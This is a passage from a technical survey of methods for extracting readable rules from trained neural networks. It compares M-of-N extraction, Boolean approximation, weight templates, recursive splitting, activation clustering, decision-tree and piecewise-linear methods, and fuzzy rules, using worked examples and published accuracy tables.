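Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology, using networks that started from approximate rules in the biological literature. The promoter problem is to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins. It has 106 examples, half of them promoters. The initial rules rejected every example, so they were right on 50%. The splice-junction problem is to decide whether the middle of a 60-nucleotide sequence marks the start of a stretch that the cell cuts out, the end of one, or neither. They used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples, and the initial rules were right on 61%.

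They ran tenfold cross-validation ten times. Each run divides the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. For comparison, they included C4.5, which ignores the initial rules, and two programs that use the initial rules without a neural network: EITHER, which edits the rules, and LINUS, which gives the rules' conclusions to C4.5 as extra features.

On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate on test examples than the rules from all the other methods, and not significantly different from the networks themselves. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, give their accuracy as 93% to 96%. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and only the subset rules were clearly worse. Someone who only wanted accurate rules for splice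 junctions could therefore have used C4.5 or LINUS without training a neural network.

The two extraction methods differ more in the number of rules they produce. Subset search produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. A subset list for promoters, shortened enough to print, was right on only 75% of test examples. The M-of-N set that Towell and Shavlik print for the same network has nine rules, fewer than the 14 they started with. One initial rule required all six nucleotides of a particular sequence to match, while one of the extracted rules for the same region requires any three of five. This makes biological sense, because a protein can bind to DNA if enough of the possible bonds form. The network had also learned not to use the initial rules about the twist of the DNA helix. EITHER dropped these rules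 too, so their removal probably reflects the data rather than the extraction method.

The nine rules can still be hard to read because five of them are weighted sums, some with negative weights, and a reader has to do arithmetic to apply them. Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky" but vastly more comprehensible than the 3,000 connections it came from. Their published rule counts were taken before step 6, which can turn one weighted rule into several simpler ones.

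On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were slightly more accurate on test examples than the networks. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the networks overfitting accidental features of their training examples. They think deleting light groups of weights, like pruning, removes some of these features. Two observations support this explanation. In earlier tests, the rules had also been more accurate than the networks on promoters, but that advantage vanished when Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting. The rules also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the networks did. The higher accuracy is useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but it also means that the rules disagree with the network on some examples.

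Nobody knows the right rule for real data, so there is no way to check whether extraction recovers it. Towell and Shavlik therefore used two of the artificial MONK's problems, which have 432 possible cases. The first is to decide whether a figure's head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. The second is to decide whether exactly two of six features have a particular value. In disjunctive normal form, the second rule needs 15 conjunctions of six conditions each, but it can be written in one line as "at least 2 of the six, and not at least 3".

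Towell and Shavlik built networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules. They then increased the number of training examples until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 cases correctly. In all but one of the comparisons, the M-of-N rules needed fewer examples than the network did. Subset search was erratic. In one comparison it never recovered the first problem, although the network had learned it reliably from half the cases. Seven of the 15 damaged rule sets for the second problem produced networks that could not fit their training examples, and extraction rarely recovered the concept from those networks.

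All of these networks started from rules, which limits how far the results generalise. The initial rules give many connections the same weight, and after training the weights still fall into loose groups. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* acknowledges that randomly initialised networks violate the method's assumptions, and suggests that training methods that pull weights into groups might help. The starting rules also supply names for the hidden units, such as "minus35", which refers to a region about 35 nucleotides before the gene. These names remain meaningful only if each unit keeps roughly its original role during training. Towell and Shavlik found that units usually did, but they cite other work warning that this may not hold in general.

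### The nearest Boolean function

Tsukimoto needs no starting rules and makes no assumption about how the network was trained. The method approximates each unit with a Boolean function, which is a function of on/off inputs whose value is always 0 or 1. A later patent by Tsukimoto, *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*, gives the reasoning. List the unit's activation f on each of its 2^n input combinations, and list the values g of a Boolean function on the same combinations. The squared distance between the two lists is

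(f1 − g1)² + (f2 − g2)² + … over all 2^n combinations

Each g appears in only one term, so the terms can be minimised separately. The nearest Boolean function is therefore 1 wherever the activation is at least 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. For a sigmoid unit this is the usual threshold function, but the geometry also justifies the cut at 0.5, and the squared distance measures the error that rounding introduces. In the four-input example network, h1 has activations of 0.05, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.73, and its squared distance from "x1 and x2" is 0.22. Doubling its weights and bias reduces the squared distance to 0.04.

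Calculating 2^n activations is impractical for a unit with many inputs, so Tsukimoto tests conjunctions instead. A conjunction belongs in the description if the activation is at least 0.5 on every input combination it covers. One calculation settles this, because the lowest activation occurs when all the inputs that the conjunction leaves out take their least favourable values:

bias + weights of the inputs that must be on + negative weights of the inputs left out ≥ 0

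This is the same guarantee that subset search uses. The difference lies in how Tsukimoto organises the search, which goes from short conjunctions to long ones, skips any that a shorter one already covers, and stops at a chosen length. The patent works through this unit:

sigmoid(0.6x1 + 0.2x2 + 0.2x3 + 0.2x4 + 0.05x5 − 0.5)

Among single conditions, only x1 passes, with 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so any conjunction that contains x1 is redundant. No pair of the remaining inputs passes, since the best reaches only 0.4. Among the triples, "x2 and x3 and x4" passes with 0.6, while "x2 and x3 and x5" reaches only 0.45. No other conjunctions are left to try, so the unit is exactly "x1 or (x2 and x3 and x4)".

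Limiting the length of the conjunctions makes the search polynomial, so its time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. With n inputs there are at most n conjunctions of one condition, n(n − 1)/2 of two and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 of three, so with a limit of k, the number grows roughly as n^k. For 228 inputs and a limit of three, that is about two million conjunctions, which a computer can easily test.

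A low limit works well when a few strong inputs determine the unit's output, but very badly when many weak inputs add up. A limit of two would reduce the five-input unit to "x1", which is wrong on only two of the 32 input combinations. For the unit that needs 10 of its 20 inputs, a limit of nine finds no conjunction, so the extracted description would be "never on", although the unit is on for 59% of input combinations.

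The patent describes two further shortcuts. The first considers only input combinations that occur in the training data, because Tsukimoto regards the network's behaviour on other combinations as a guess. For example, a data set of votes in the US Congress has 16 yes/no features and thus 65,536 possible combinations, and the training data covers less than 1% of them. The second shortcut takes the worst case only over inputs with large weights and uses the average contribution of the rest. Both make the rules shorter but give up the guarantee. With the first, a conjunction can be accepted because the training data contains no counterexample, but the network may contradict it on new inputs.

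An example in the patent also shows how easily a correct description of a unit can mislead. A network with four hidden units has learned "x or y, but not both". Tsukimoto reads the first hidden unit as "x and not y" and the second as "y and not x", which is correct at the 0.5 cut, and concludes that the other two units could be deleted without affecting the network. The weights in the patent show that this is wrong. When x and y are both off, the first unit still has an activation of 0.30 and the second 0.25. Their output weights are 5.22 and 5.24, so together they add 2.9 to the output unit's net input, which outweighs its bias of −2.19. Without the other two hidden units, the network would wrongly output yes when both inputs are off. In the full network, the third hidden unit, with an output weight of −4.88, prevents this.

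### Matching weights to templates

Alexander and Mozer start with the rules and look for the one whose weights are most like the unit's. A template is a pattern of weights that computes a given M-of-N rule. It is simplest when inputs are −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. Each of the N inputs in the rule then gets a weight of p, or −p if its condition contains "not", and all other inputs get 0. The bias is (1 + N − 2M)p. The net input is p when exactly M conditions are true and −p when one fewer is true, so the unit switches on only when at least M conditions are true.

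A unit has far too many possible M-of-N templates to try them all. With k inputs, there are 2k × 3^(k−1), which is 393,660 for 10 inputs and more than 46 billion for 20. Alexander and Mozer show that almost all of these can never be the best match. For each M and N, the only template that can be worth trying is the one that uses the N inputs with the largest absolute weights, and it can be skipped too unless its bias has the same sign as the unit's. That leaves 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20, and the number grows with the square of k.

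Each remaining template still needs a value for p. The value that brings the template closest to the unit's actual weights and bias is

p = (sum of the N largest weights, ignoring sign + (1 + N − 2M)b) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²)

The method calculates this for every template and chooses the one with the smallest squared distance from the unit. If that distance is still large compared with the weights, the unit does not really follow an M-of-N rule. If p is small, the unit often operates in the middle of its sigmoid, so the binary reading is doubtful. Tsukimoto's patent describes a related check, which sums the squared differences between the extracted function and the unit's activations and includes more inputs if the total is too large.

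The warnings matter because a template can have weights similar to a unit's but behave differently. For example, if a unit has weights of 3, 1.4 and 1.4, a bias of 0, and inputs of −1 or 1, x1 always determines the answer, because 3 is greater than 1.4 + 1.4. Yet the nearest template is "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}", with p = 1.93 and a squared distance of 1.7, compared with 3.9 for the "x1" template. The extracted rule is therefore wrong on two of the eight input combinations. The squared distance is 13% of the squared length of the unit's weight vector, which should make a reader suspicious, because the average was never above 2.2% on Alexander and Mozer's simple logic problems, where the extracted rules were perfect.

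Some units compute slightly more complex rules, such as an M-of-N rule joined by "and" or "or" to a few extra conditions. Adding templates for these rules raises the count to 150 for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20, which is still manageable.

Alexander and Mozer also tried the method on real data, with these average accuracies on test cases:

| Problem | Network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |
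| Party from votes in Congress | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 95.8% | 95.2% |

Extraction barely reduced accuracy on the last two problems, but reduced it by 6.6 percentage points on promoters. The promoter description it produced is a single rule that requires any 5 of 13 named nucleotides, which would otherwise take 1,287 conjunctions to write out. Alexander and Mozer accept that Towell and Shavlik's method will usually be more accurate, but point out that it takes much more computation, requires the training data, and often produces rules that are weighted sums.

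### Splitting a unit recursively

Grouping and templates both replace the unit with a simpler one. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, keep the unit as it is and look for a compact way to write it exactly. They first rewrite it so that every weight is positive. A term such as −5x2 becomes 5(not x2) − 5, and the constant moves to the other side, so that 3x1 − 5x2 + 6x3 ≥ 5 becomes

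6x3 + 5(not x2) + 3x1 ≥ 10

with the weights in descending order. The number on the right is the threshold. The algorithm then looks at the largest weight. If that weight alone reaches the threshold, the rule is "this input or …", and the algorithm continues with the remaining inputs and the same threshold. If the remaining inputs together cannot reach the threshold, the largest one is indispensable. The rule is then "this input and …", and the algorithm subtracts its weight from the threshold before it continues.

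One of Liu and colleagues' examples is

0.5x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.1(x3 + x4 + x5 + x6) ≥ 1

Without x1, the other inputs reach only 0.8, so x1 is indispensable and the threshold falls to 0.5. Without x2, the last four reach only 0.4, so x2 is indispensable too, and the threshold falls to 0.1. Each of the last four inputs can now reach it alone. The result is

x1 and x2 and (x3 or x4 or x5 or x6)

Tsukimoto's method describes the same unit with four conjunctions, each of which repeats x1 and x2.

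If the largest weight is neither sufficient nor indispensable, the algorithm checks whether the unit is an M-of-N rule over all its remaining inputs. It is one if the M smallest weights add up to at least the threshold and the M − 1 largest add up to less than it. For weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8, the two smallest add up to 0.8 and the largest alone is 0.5, so the unit is "at least 2 of 5". The weights do not have to be equal, or even close enough to fall into one group.

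If this check fails as well, the algorithm splits the unit into two cases, one with the largest-weight input on and one that works without it, and applies the whole procedure to each. For example, Craven's five-input unit has the positive form 6p + 4q + 4r + 4(not t) ≥ 13. The last three terms add up to at most 12, so p is indispensable, and the threshold for the other three falls to 7. None of these three is sufficient or indispensable, but any two add up to 8, while one alone gives only 4. The algorithm therefore returns "p and at least 2 of {q, r, not t}" without first listing the three conjunctions.

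The worst case is still exponential, and a very small weight can trigger it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. This is equivalent to the rule "at least 3 of the first six inputs", because any three of those reach at least 30 and two of them plus the last input reach at most 24. But the weight of 1 makes the M-of-N check fail, and the algorithm produces a nested expression several lines long. Liu and colleagues suggest also trying to split on the smallest weight and keeping the shorter result, which takes considerably more time. For this unit, it would be faster to apply the arithmetical test in Towell and Shavlik's third step, which would delete the last input and let the M-of-N check succeed.

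### What speaks for each method

The unit that is on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on, with equal weights, brings out the differences.

| Method | Cost for a unit with n inputs | Exact for the unit? | Result for "at least 10 of 20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset search without limits | exponential | yes | 184,756 conjunctions |
| Towell and Shavlik | roughly cubic, plus retraining of biases | not in general | one rule |
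| Tsukimoto, up to k conditions | grows as n^k | only if k is large enough | nothing if k is below 10 |
| Alexander and Mozer | about n²/4 templates | not in general | one rule |
| Liu and colleagues | exponential at worst, often polynomial | yes | one rule |

The rule here is both exact and short because the weights are equal, but trained weights are rarely this regular. A counting argument by Liu and colleagues suggests that short exact forms are rare. With n inputs, at most n! × 5^n functions have the nested "and/or" form that their first procedure finds, while threshold units can compute at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) functions. For 20 inputs, fewer than one threshold function in 10^24 has the nested form, and M-of-N rules are rarer still. Training does not pick functions at random, so short exact forms are more common in trained units than this count suggests. But for a wide unit with irregular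 weights, the choice is often between a long exact description and a short approximate one.

The recursive algorithm is the best first attempt for a reader who needs to know exactly when a unit is on. It needs no training data or preset limit on distance or length, and any short rule it returns is correct on every input. Tsukimoto's method suits units that a few large weights dominate, and its plain conjunctions are easy to check one by one. Templates take the least work for a quick survey of many units, provided that someone checks the warnings. Towell and Shavlik's method has the best results on a hard real problem and is the natural choice for networks that began as rules, but there is much less reason to expect the same success with other networks.

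Pruning makes the choice less important. Ten remaining inputs have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can check them all almost instantly and then look for an M-of-N rule that covers the same cases. The shortcuts help most on units with dozens of inputs or more.

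## Describing a unit whose output takes intermediate values

The binary reading fails on the four-input example network because each hidden unit has three activations, 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73, with three different effects on the output. The natural repair is to describe each unit with three values as well. A level is a representative value that stands in for a range of activations, and here the three activations can serve as the levels. Two units with three levels each have nine combinations, and the sign of 4h1 + 4h2 − 3.5 gives the answer for each one:

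| | h2 at 0.05 | h2 at 0.27 | h2 at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h1 at 0.05** | no | no | no |
| **h1 at 0.27** | no | no | yes |
| **h1 at 0.73** | no | yes | yes |

Three of the nine combinations of levels give yes. A unit's levels correspond to neither, one or both of its inputs being on, so these combinations are "one of the first pair and both of the second", "both of the first and one of the second" and "all four". Together they are equivalent to "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, x4}", which is what the network computes.

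A middle level lies between two cuts, so describing it takes two threshold conditions. For example, h1 is above 0.5 when its net input is at least 0, which means "x1 and x2". It is above 0.16 when its net input is at least −1.66, which means "x1 or x2". h1 is at the middle level when the second condition holds and the first does not. The methods for nearly binary units can describe each condition, but they don't determine where to put the cuts. Placing them is easy for a unit with three activations, but a unit with many inputs, or with inputs that vary continuously, can have thousands of activations.

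### Clustering activations into levels

The NeuroRule system of Lu and colleagues finds levels by grouping the activations that occur on the training data. For each hidden unit it works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1.
2. Make the first training example's activation the first level.
3. For each further example, find the nearest level. If it is within ε, the activation joins it. Otherwise the activation starts a new level.
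4. Replace each level with the average of the activations that joined it.
5. Run the network on the training data with every hidden activation replaced by its level. If accuracy falls below the required figure, reduce ε and start again.

Nobody chooses the number of levels directly. It follows from ε, and the accuracy test decides when ε is small enough.

In the example network, the number of levels depends on the required accuracy. Suppose the network's original answers are correct. With ε = 0.3, the activations 0.05 and 0.27 form one level and 0.73 forms another. The network then gets (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) wrong, as the binary reading does, so its accuracy is 87.5%. This fails a 90% requirement, and reducing ε to 0.2 gives three levels and no errors, whereas with an 85% requirement the procedure stops at two levels and leaves both errors. The order of the examples can also change the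 number of levels. With ε = 0.5, h1 gets two levels if the first example's activation is 0.05, but only one if it is 0.27, because both other activations are then within 0.5 of it.

On the artificial task of grouping people by age and salary, the pruned network had 7 inputs and 3 hidden units, whose activations could range from −1 to 1. A tolerance of 0.6 preserved its accuracy and gave these levels:

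| Hidden unit | Levels |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Lu and colleagues calculated the network's output for each one and found that five gave "Group A". Three rules cover those five:

- unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at −1;
- unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 1 and unit 3 is at −1;
- unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at 0.24.

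Unit 3 needs three levels because its middle level, 0.24, cannot merge with either neighbour. When unit 1 is at −1 and unit 2 is at 0, the Group A output is 0.93 with unit 3 at 0.24 but 0.11 with unit 3 at 1. When unit 1 is at 1 instead, the output is 0.89 with unit 3 at −1 but 0.00 with unit 3 at 0.24. Unit 1 has one level too many, since 0 and 1 lead to the same answer in every combination. Clustering does not detect this because it uses only the distances between activations, not their effects.

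The last step describes each level in terms of the inputs. No hidden unit had more than five inputs left, so Lu and colleagues could list the input combinations. Unit 2, for example, has level 1 if the salary is at least 100,000 or the age is at least 40, and level 0 otherwise. Substituting these conditions for the levels gave four rules for Group A, with everyone else in Group B. C4.5's rule-writing program produced 18 rules for the same task. On a harder task that also involved education, NeuroRule produced five rules for Group A and C4.5 produced ten. On a test set of 10,000 cases, two of NeuroRule's five rules were correct for every case they covered, and the least accurate was correct for 78% of the cases it covered.

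Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* takes the effects of the levels into account. The method starts with a separate interval for every distinct activation and merges neighbouring intervals whose examples have a similar mix of classes, as measured by a chi-squared statistic. It skips any merger that would create a conflict, meaning two examples of different classes with the same levels in every hidden unit. In the four-input network, merging the two lower levels of h1 would create a conflict between (1,0,1,1), a yes, and (0,0,1,1), a no. Merging the two upper levels would create one between (1,1,1,0) and (1,0,1,0). The method therefore keeps all three levels without requiring a choice of ε.

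It also handles continuous inputs, which have no finite list of combinations. In a network for diagnosing heart disease, one of the cuts on the second hidden unit was at 0.47. The unit's activation rises steadily with its net input, so "activation at least 0.47" means exactly the same as "net input at least 0.51", and this is an inequality in the unit's inputs. Setiono and Liu report these averages on test data:

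| Data set | Pruned network | Extracted rules | C4.5 rules | Number extracted | Number from C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 83.8% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 6.6 | 14.6 |
| Boston housing | 81.5% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Breast cancer | 94.6% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Sonar | 88.6% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 7.0 | 9.7 |

None of the differences in accuracy between the extracted rules and C4.5's is statistically significant, but all the differences in the number of rules are. Comparing the number of rules makes the extracted rules look simpler relative to C4.5's than they are, because a condition in a C4.5 rule tests one feature, while a condition in the extracted heart disease rules compares a weighted sum of seven features with a threshold.

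### Letting a decision tree place the cuts

Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED (2001) leaves the choice of cuts to C4.5. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the hidden activations.
2. Grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from those activations. Each test in the tree compares one hidden unit with a cut.
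3. Take each test, such as "h2 is above 0.5", and label every training example according to whether it passes.
4. Grow another tree that predicts this label from the inputs.
5. Substitute the second set of rules into the first.

In one illustration, the first tree gives the rule "if h2 is above 0.5 and h1 is at most 0.6, then class 1". The method then only has to explain when these two conditions hold, not how the units behave over the rest of their ranges. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* completes the example with two inputs, a number i0 and a category i1. Suppose that h1 is at most 0.6 when i0 is at most 0.4, and that h2 is above 0.5 when i0 is above 0.5 or i1 is a or b. Since i0 cannot be both at most 0.4 and above 0.5, the remaining rule is "if i0 is at most 0.4 and i1 is a or b, then class 1".

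On all sixteen inputs of the four-input network, a tree grown until every branch gives a single answer finds both cuts on each hidden unit. It tests h1 at 0.5 first, because that cut separates yes from no best, and it ends with two paths to yes:

- h1 is above 0.5 and h2 is above 0.16;
- h1 is between 0.16 and 0.5, and h2 is above 0.5.

With the conditions replaced by their descriptions, the two paths again state "at least 3 of 4".

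Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, use C5.0, the successor to C4.5, in much the same way, but keep the rules for each layer separate instead of merging them. They trained a small network with two hidden layers to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit in the second hidden layer had these activations:

| Inputs | Activation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| both off | −0.44 | 0 |
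| second on | −0.23 | 1 |
| first on | 0.52 | 1 |
| both on | −0.37 | 0 |

The program cut the unit's range at −0.37, which separates the answers perfectly. A cut at zero, the middle of the range, would have put the "second on" case on the wrong side. The program then expressed the condition "at most −0.37" in terms of a unit in the first hidden layer. That unit's activation was 0.22 with both inputs off, 0.70 or 0.75 with one on, and 0.92 with both on. The condition holds when the activation is at most 0.22 or above 0.75. If the unit had been treated as binary, it would have been "on" in all four cases and provided no information. The program described the whole network with six rules.

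Trieu and Son's larger tests used 1,000 examples with ten features that vary between 0 and 1. In the first test, the answer depended on whether exactly one of two features rounded to 1. The best rules were right on 94.0% of test cases, compared with 96.3% for the network and 84.4% for a decision tree trained directly on the data. In the second test, the answer depended on three features in a similar way. The best rules reached 83.4%, the network 91.9% and the direct tree only 52.3%, hardly better than guessing. The network had therefore learned a pattern that a tree could not learn from the data alone, but extraction lost a good part of it. Trieu and Son infer fidelity by comparing the two accuracy figures, which leaves it quite uncertain. With accuracies of 83.4% and 91.9%, the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of cases.

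The extracted programs grow in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that they may be hard to read. The programs were still useful for finding a smaller network. On the harder task, the rules relied on only a few of the 128 hidden units, and a new network with 10 hidden units was just as accurate.

CRED has two limitations. *NN2Rules* notes that it needs the training data as well as the network. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) notes that it works only with a single hidden layer, a restriction that DeepRED removes.

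### Replacing the curve with straight lines

Levels work well for networks that sort cases into classes. But a network that predicts a number, such as a price, can make only a few different predictions if each hidden unit has only a few levels. *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, by Setiono, Leow and Thong, presents REFANN, a method that keeps the predictions continuous by replacing each hidden unit's S-shaped curve with three straight lines.

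The units use the function tanh, which resembles the logistic sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. The middle line passes through zero with a slope of 1, the slope of the curve there. The outer lines touch the curve at xm and −xm, where xm is the largest net input that the unit receives on the training data. The lines meet at x0 and −x0, where

x0 = (tanh(xm) − xm × s) / tanh(xm)², and s = 1 − tanh(xm)² is the slope of the curve at xm

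If xm is 2, for example, the approximation is worst where the lines meet. It gives 0.89 there, while the curve gives 0.71.

Each unit's output now follows one of three lines, and a choice of line for every unit defines a region of the input space. Inside a region, each unit's output is a linear function of the inputs, and so is the network's output. A rule therefore has the form "if the inputs are in this region, the output is this weighted sum".

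The same idea works on the four-input network, because a logistic sigmoid is a rescaled tanh. The middle line becomes 0.5 + net/4, and it applies to net inputs between about −1.55 and 1.55. Both hidden units are on it whenever each pair has at least one input on, and the output unit's net input is then approximately

2(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) − 5.5

This reaches zero when at least three inputs are on. If both inputs in either pair are off, that pair's hidden unit is on the lower line and the output is always no. The result is again "at least 3 of 4", but now a single formula expresses it directly.

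Setiono and colleagues give the example of predicting a computer's performance from its memory and other specifications. Pruning left one hidden unit, and the training data used only two of its three lines, so there were two rules. Both rules add up the same four features in the same proportions, but above a certain total each feature counts about 4.4 times as much. The mean error was 13.0 for the rules, 11.5 for the network and 35.4 for an ordinary linear regression. This was a favourable example, since the averages over ten train-and-test splits were 30.0 for the rules and 27.4 for the networks. The table gives such averages for five of their ten data sets:

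| Data set | Hidden units after pruning | Mean error, network | Mean error, rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer recurrence time | 1.0 | 25.52 | 25.54 | 2.3 |
| Computer performance | 2.0 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 5.1 |
| Car fuel consumption | 3.3 | 1.80 | 2.11 | 10.7 |
| Artificial data, second set | 5.0 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 34.8 |
| Boston house prices | 6.8 | 2.27 | 2.56 | 67.5 |

Replacing the curves raised the error by between 0.1% and 21% across all ten data sets. The rules still predicted better than several kinds of regression tree on most of them. But 67 linear formulas for house prices explain little, and Setiono and colleagues recommend using the network for predictions when the rules are many and much less accurate than the network.

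More line segments would follow the curve more closely. *Development of the Enhanced Piece-Wise Linear Neural Network Algorithm* describes a method that can place more than two breakpoints on each curve, but this increases the number of possible regions. ReLU units need no approximation because their activation function already consists of two straight lines. The method in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) uses this property to convert a network into an exactly equivalent decision tree.

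### Cuts from data and cuts from weights

NeuroRule, NeuroLinear and CRED all place their cuts using activations on the training data, so they can miss a cut that isn't needed to fit that data. Suppose the training data for the four-input network contains every input except (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1). On the remaining fourteen, the output is yes exactly when h1 or h2 is above 0.5. CRED's decision tree then stops after one cut on each unit, NeuroRule's accuracy test passes with two levels, and NeuroLinear finds no conflict that prevents it from merging the two lower levels. All three methods return "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)", the same rule as the binary reading, which is correct on all fourteen training inputs but wrong on both missing ones.

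The exact position of a cut can be arbitrary too. Trieu and Son's program cut at −0.37 because one example had that activation and the next had one of −0.23. Any cut between the two would have fitted the data equally well, but with continuous inputs, a new case could easily have an activation of −0.30.

Alternatively, the cuts can be calculated from the weights. The four-input network outputs yes when h1 is at least 0.875 − h2, so the three possible values of h2 give three candidate cuts on h1, at 0.83, 0.61 and 0.14. The first is irrelevant because h1 never exceeds 0.73, and the other two separate the three levels of h1. This calculation uses no training data, so the result holds for every input.

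A hidden unit may need a different cut for each combination of values in the other hidden units. Five other units with three values each have 243 combinations, so a unit with enough different activations could need 243 cuts. With continuous inputs, no finite number of cuts is exact, because the condition "h1 + h2 is at least 0.875" has a slanted boundary that cuts on one unit at a time can only approximate with a staircase.

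Choosing where to cut a unit's output range and describing the inputs on each side are separate decisions, so a method can use data for one and weights for the other. NeuroLinear uses the data to choose its cuts but the weights to describe them, so its description of when a hidden unit's output is above 0.47 is correct even for unseen inputs. CRED uses data for both, so its input tree can introduce a second error when describing the cut. When the weights are available, NeuroLinear's approach is usually better, unless the weighted sums are too long to read.

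REFANN depends on the data less than the tree-based methods do, but more than its formulas suggest. It produces rules only for regions that contain training examples. The outer lines also keep rising beyond xm, while the real curve levels off. If xm is 1.5, the approximation gives a new case with a net input of 5 an activation of 1.54, although the unit's real activation can never exceed 1.

Thrun's validity interval analysis does not require choosing cuts in advance. As Zilke describes it, the method starts from one input, widens the permitted range of one feature at a time, and keeps the wider range only if the analysis can still certify the network's answer. The resulting rules are provably correct for every input in the range, but each covers only inputs near its starting point.

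### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy rules need no cutoffs because they allow a condition to hold to a degree between 0 and 1. Benítez and colleagues showed in 1997, according to Zilke, that a neural network is equivalent to a set of such rules. Each hidden unit becomes a rule of the form "if the net input is A, then the output is β". A is a fuzzy set, and the activation function gives the degree to which a net input belongs to it. β is the weight from the hidden unit to the output.

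For h1 in the four-input network, the rule is "if 2x1 + 2x2 − 3 is A, then the output is 4". On (1,1,0,0) the rule holds to degree 0.73, so it contributes less than 4. The fuzzy rules therefore give "no", as the network does, whereas the binary reading gives "yes". The fuzzy rules involve no rounding and match the network on every input.

But the rules are the network's own equations in different words, and they are much harder to check than ordinary rules. A single input, (1,1,0,0), refutes the rule "if x1 and x2, then yes", but no single input can refute the fuzzy rule for h1, because that rule doesn't give an answer by itself. To find out what the rules imply for a case, a reader has to calculate every degree, multiply by the weights and add up the results, which is what the network does.

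Benítez and colleagues tried to make the rules more readable by splitting the condition on the net input into a separate condition for each input. They introduced an operator called "interactive-or" to join these conditions, which combines degrees a and b into ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). Two degrees of 0.88 combine to 0.98, but adding a third condition with a degree of 0.05 reduces the total to 0.73. Adding an alternative to an ordinary "or" can never make it less true, so a reader who interprets "interactive-or" as an ordinary "or" will misread the rule.

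## Combining hidden-unit rules into rules for the output

Rules for single units still mention hidden units, but most readers want to know which inputs lead to a yes. Substitution answers this by replacing each mention of a hidden unit with that unit's own rule. The procedure is simple, but the number of rules can grow very fast.

### Substitution step by step

Consider a small network of threshold units, for which every unit's description is exact. It has four on/off inputs, p, q, r and s, and three hidden units:

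- g is on when "p and (q or r)" holds;
- k is on when "q and s" holds;
- m is on when "r and not s" holds.

The output unit's net input is g − k + 2m − 1. Substitution takes five steps:

1. Describe the output in terms of the hidden units. The net input reaches zero if m is on, or if g is on and k is off, so the rule is "m or (g and not k)".
2. Describe every hidden condition in that rule, including the negated ones. "Not k" holds when "not q or not s" does.
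3. Put the descriptions into the rule, which gives "(r and not s) or (p and (q or r) and (not q or not s))".
4. Expand the result into conjunctions. There are two ways to turn g on and two ways to turn k off, which makes four conjunctions, and m adds a fifth.
5. Delete the conjunctions that can never hold and those that others already cover.

| Conjunction | Result of step 5 |
|---|---|
| r and not s | stays |
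| p and q and not q | goes, because q cannot be both on and off |
| p and q and not s | stays |
| p and r and not q | stays |
| p and r and not s | goes, because "r and not s" covers it |

A program that compares conjunctions only two at a time can miss redundant ones. Without m, "p and r and not s" would still be redundant, because "p and q and not s" covers it when q is on and "p and r and not q" covers it when q is off.

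Negating a hidden unit's rule can produce far more conjunctions than necessary. Negation swaps "and" and "or", so negating a list of 20 conjunctions with three conditions each and multiplying out the result gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, conjunctions. "At least 3 of 6 inputs are on" is a list of this size, but its negation, "at least 4 of 6 inputs are off", takes only 15 conjunctions. Working from the weights takes much less computation. A threshold unit is off when its weighted sum is too low, and the single-unit algorithms can describe that condition directly. A decision tree requires no calculation, because the paths that end in "no" already describe the negation.

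With smooth units, a rule compares each hidden unit with a cutoff, and the same unit can appear with several cutoffs. In the four-input example network, the rule "one of h1 and h2 is above 0.5 and the other is above 0.16" expands into the four three-condition conjunctions of "at least 3 of 4". The decision tree for this network instead used the condition "h1 is between 0.16 and 0.5", which introduces a negation, so two of the four conjunctions become "x1 and not x2 and x3 and x4" and "x2 and not x1 and x3 and x4". The rules are still correct as a set, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that turning x2 on might change a yes to a no.

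### How the rules multiply

Suppose that an output unit is on when at least 3 of 5 hidden units are on, and that each hidden unit is on when at least 3 of its own 6 inputs are on. No two hidden units share an input, so there are 30 inputs. There are 10 ways to choose three of the five hidden units and 20 ways to choose three of a unit's six inputs. The flat DNF, with no hidden units left in it, therefore has

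10 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 80,000

conjunctions of nine conditions each.

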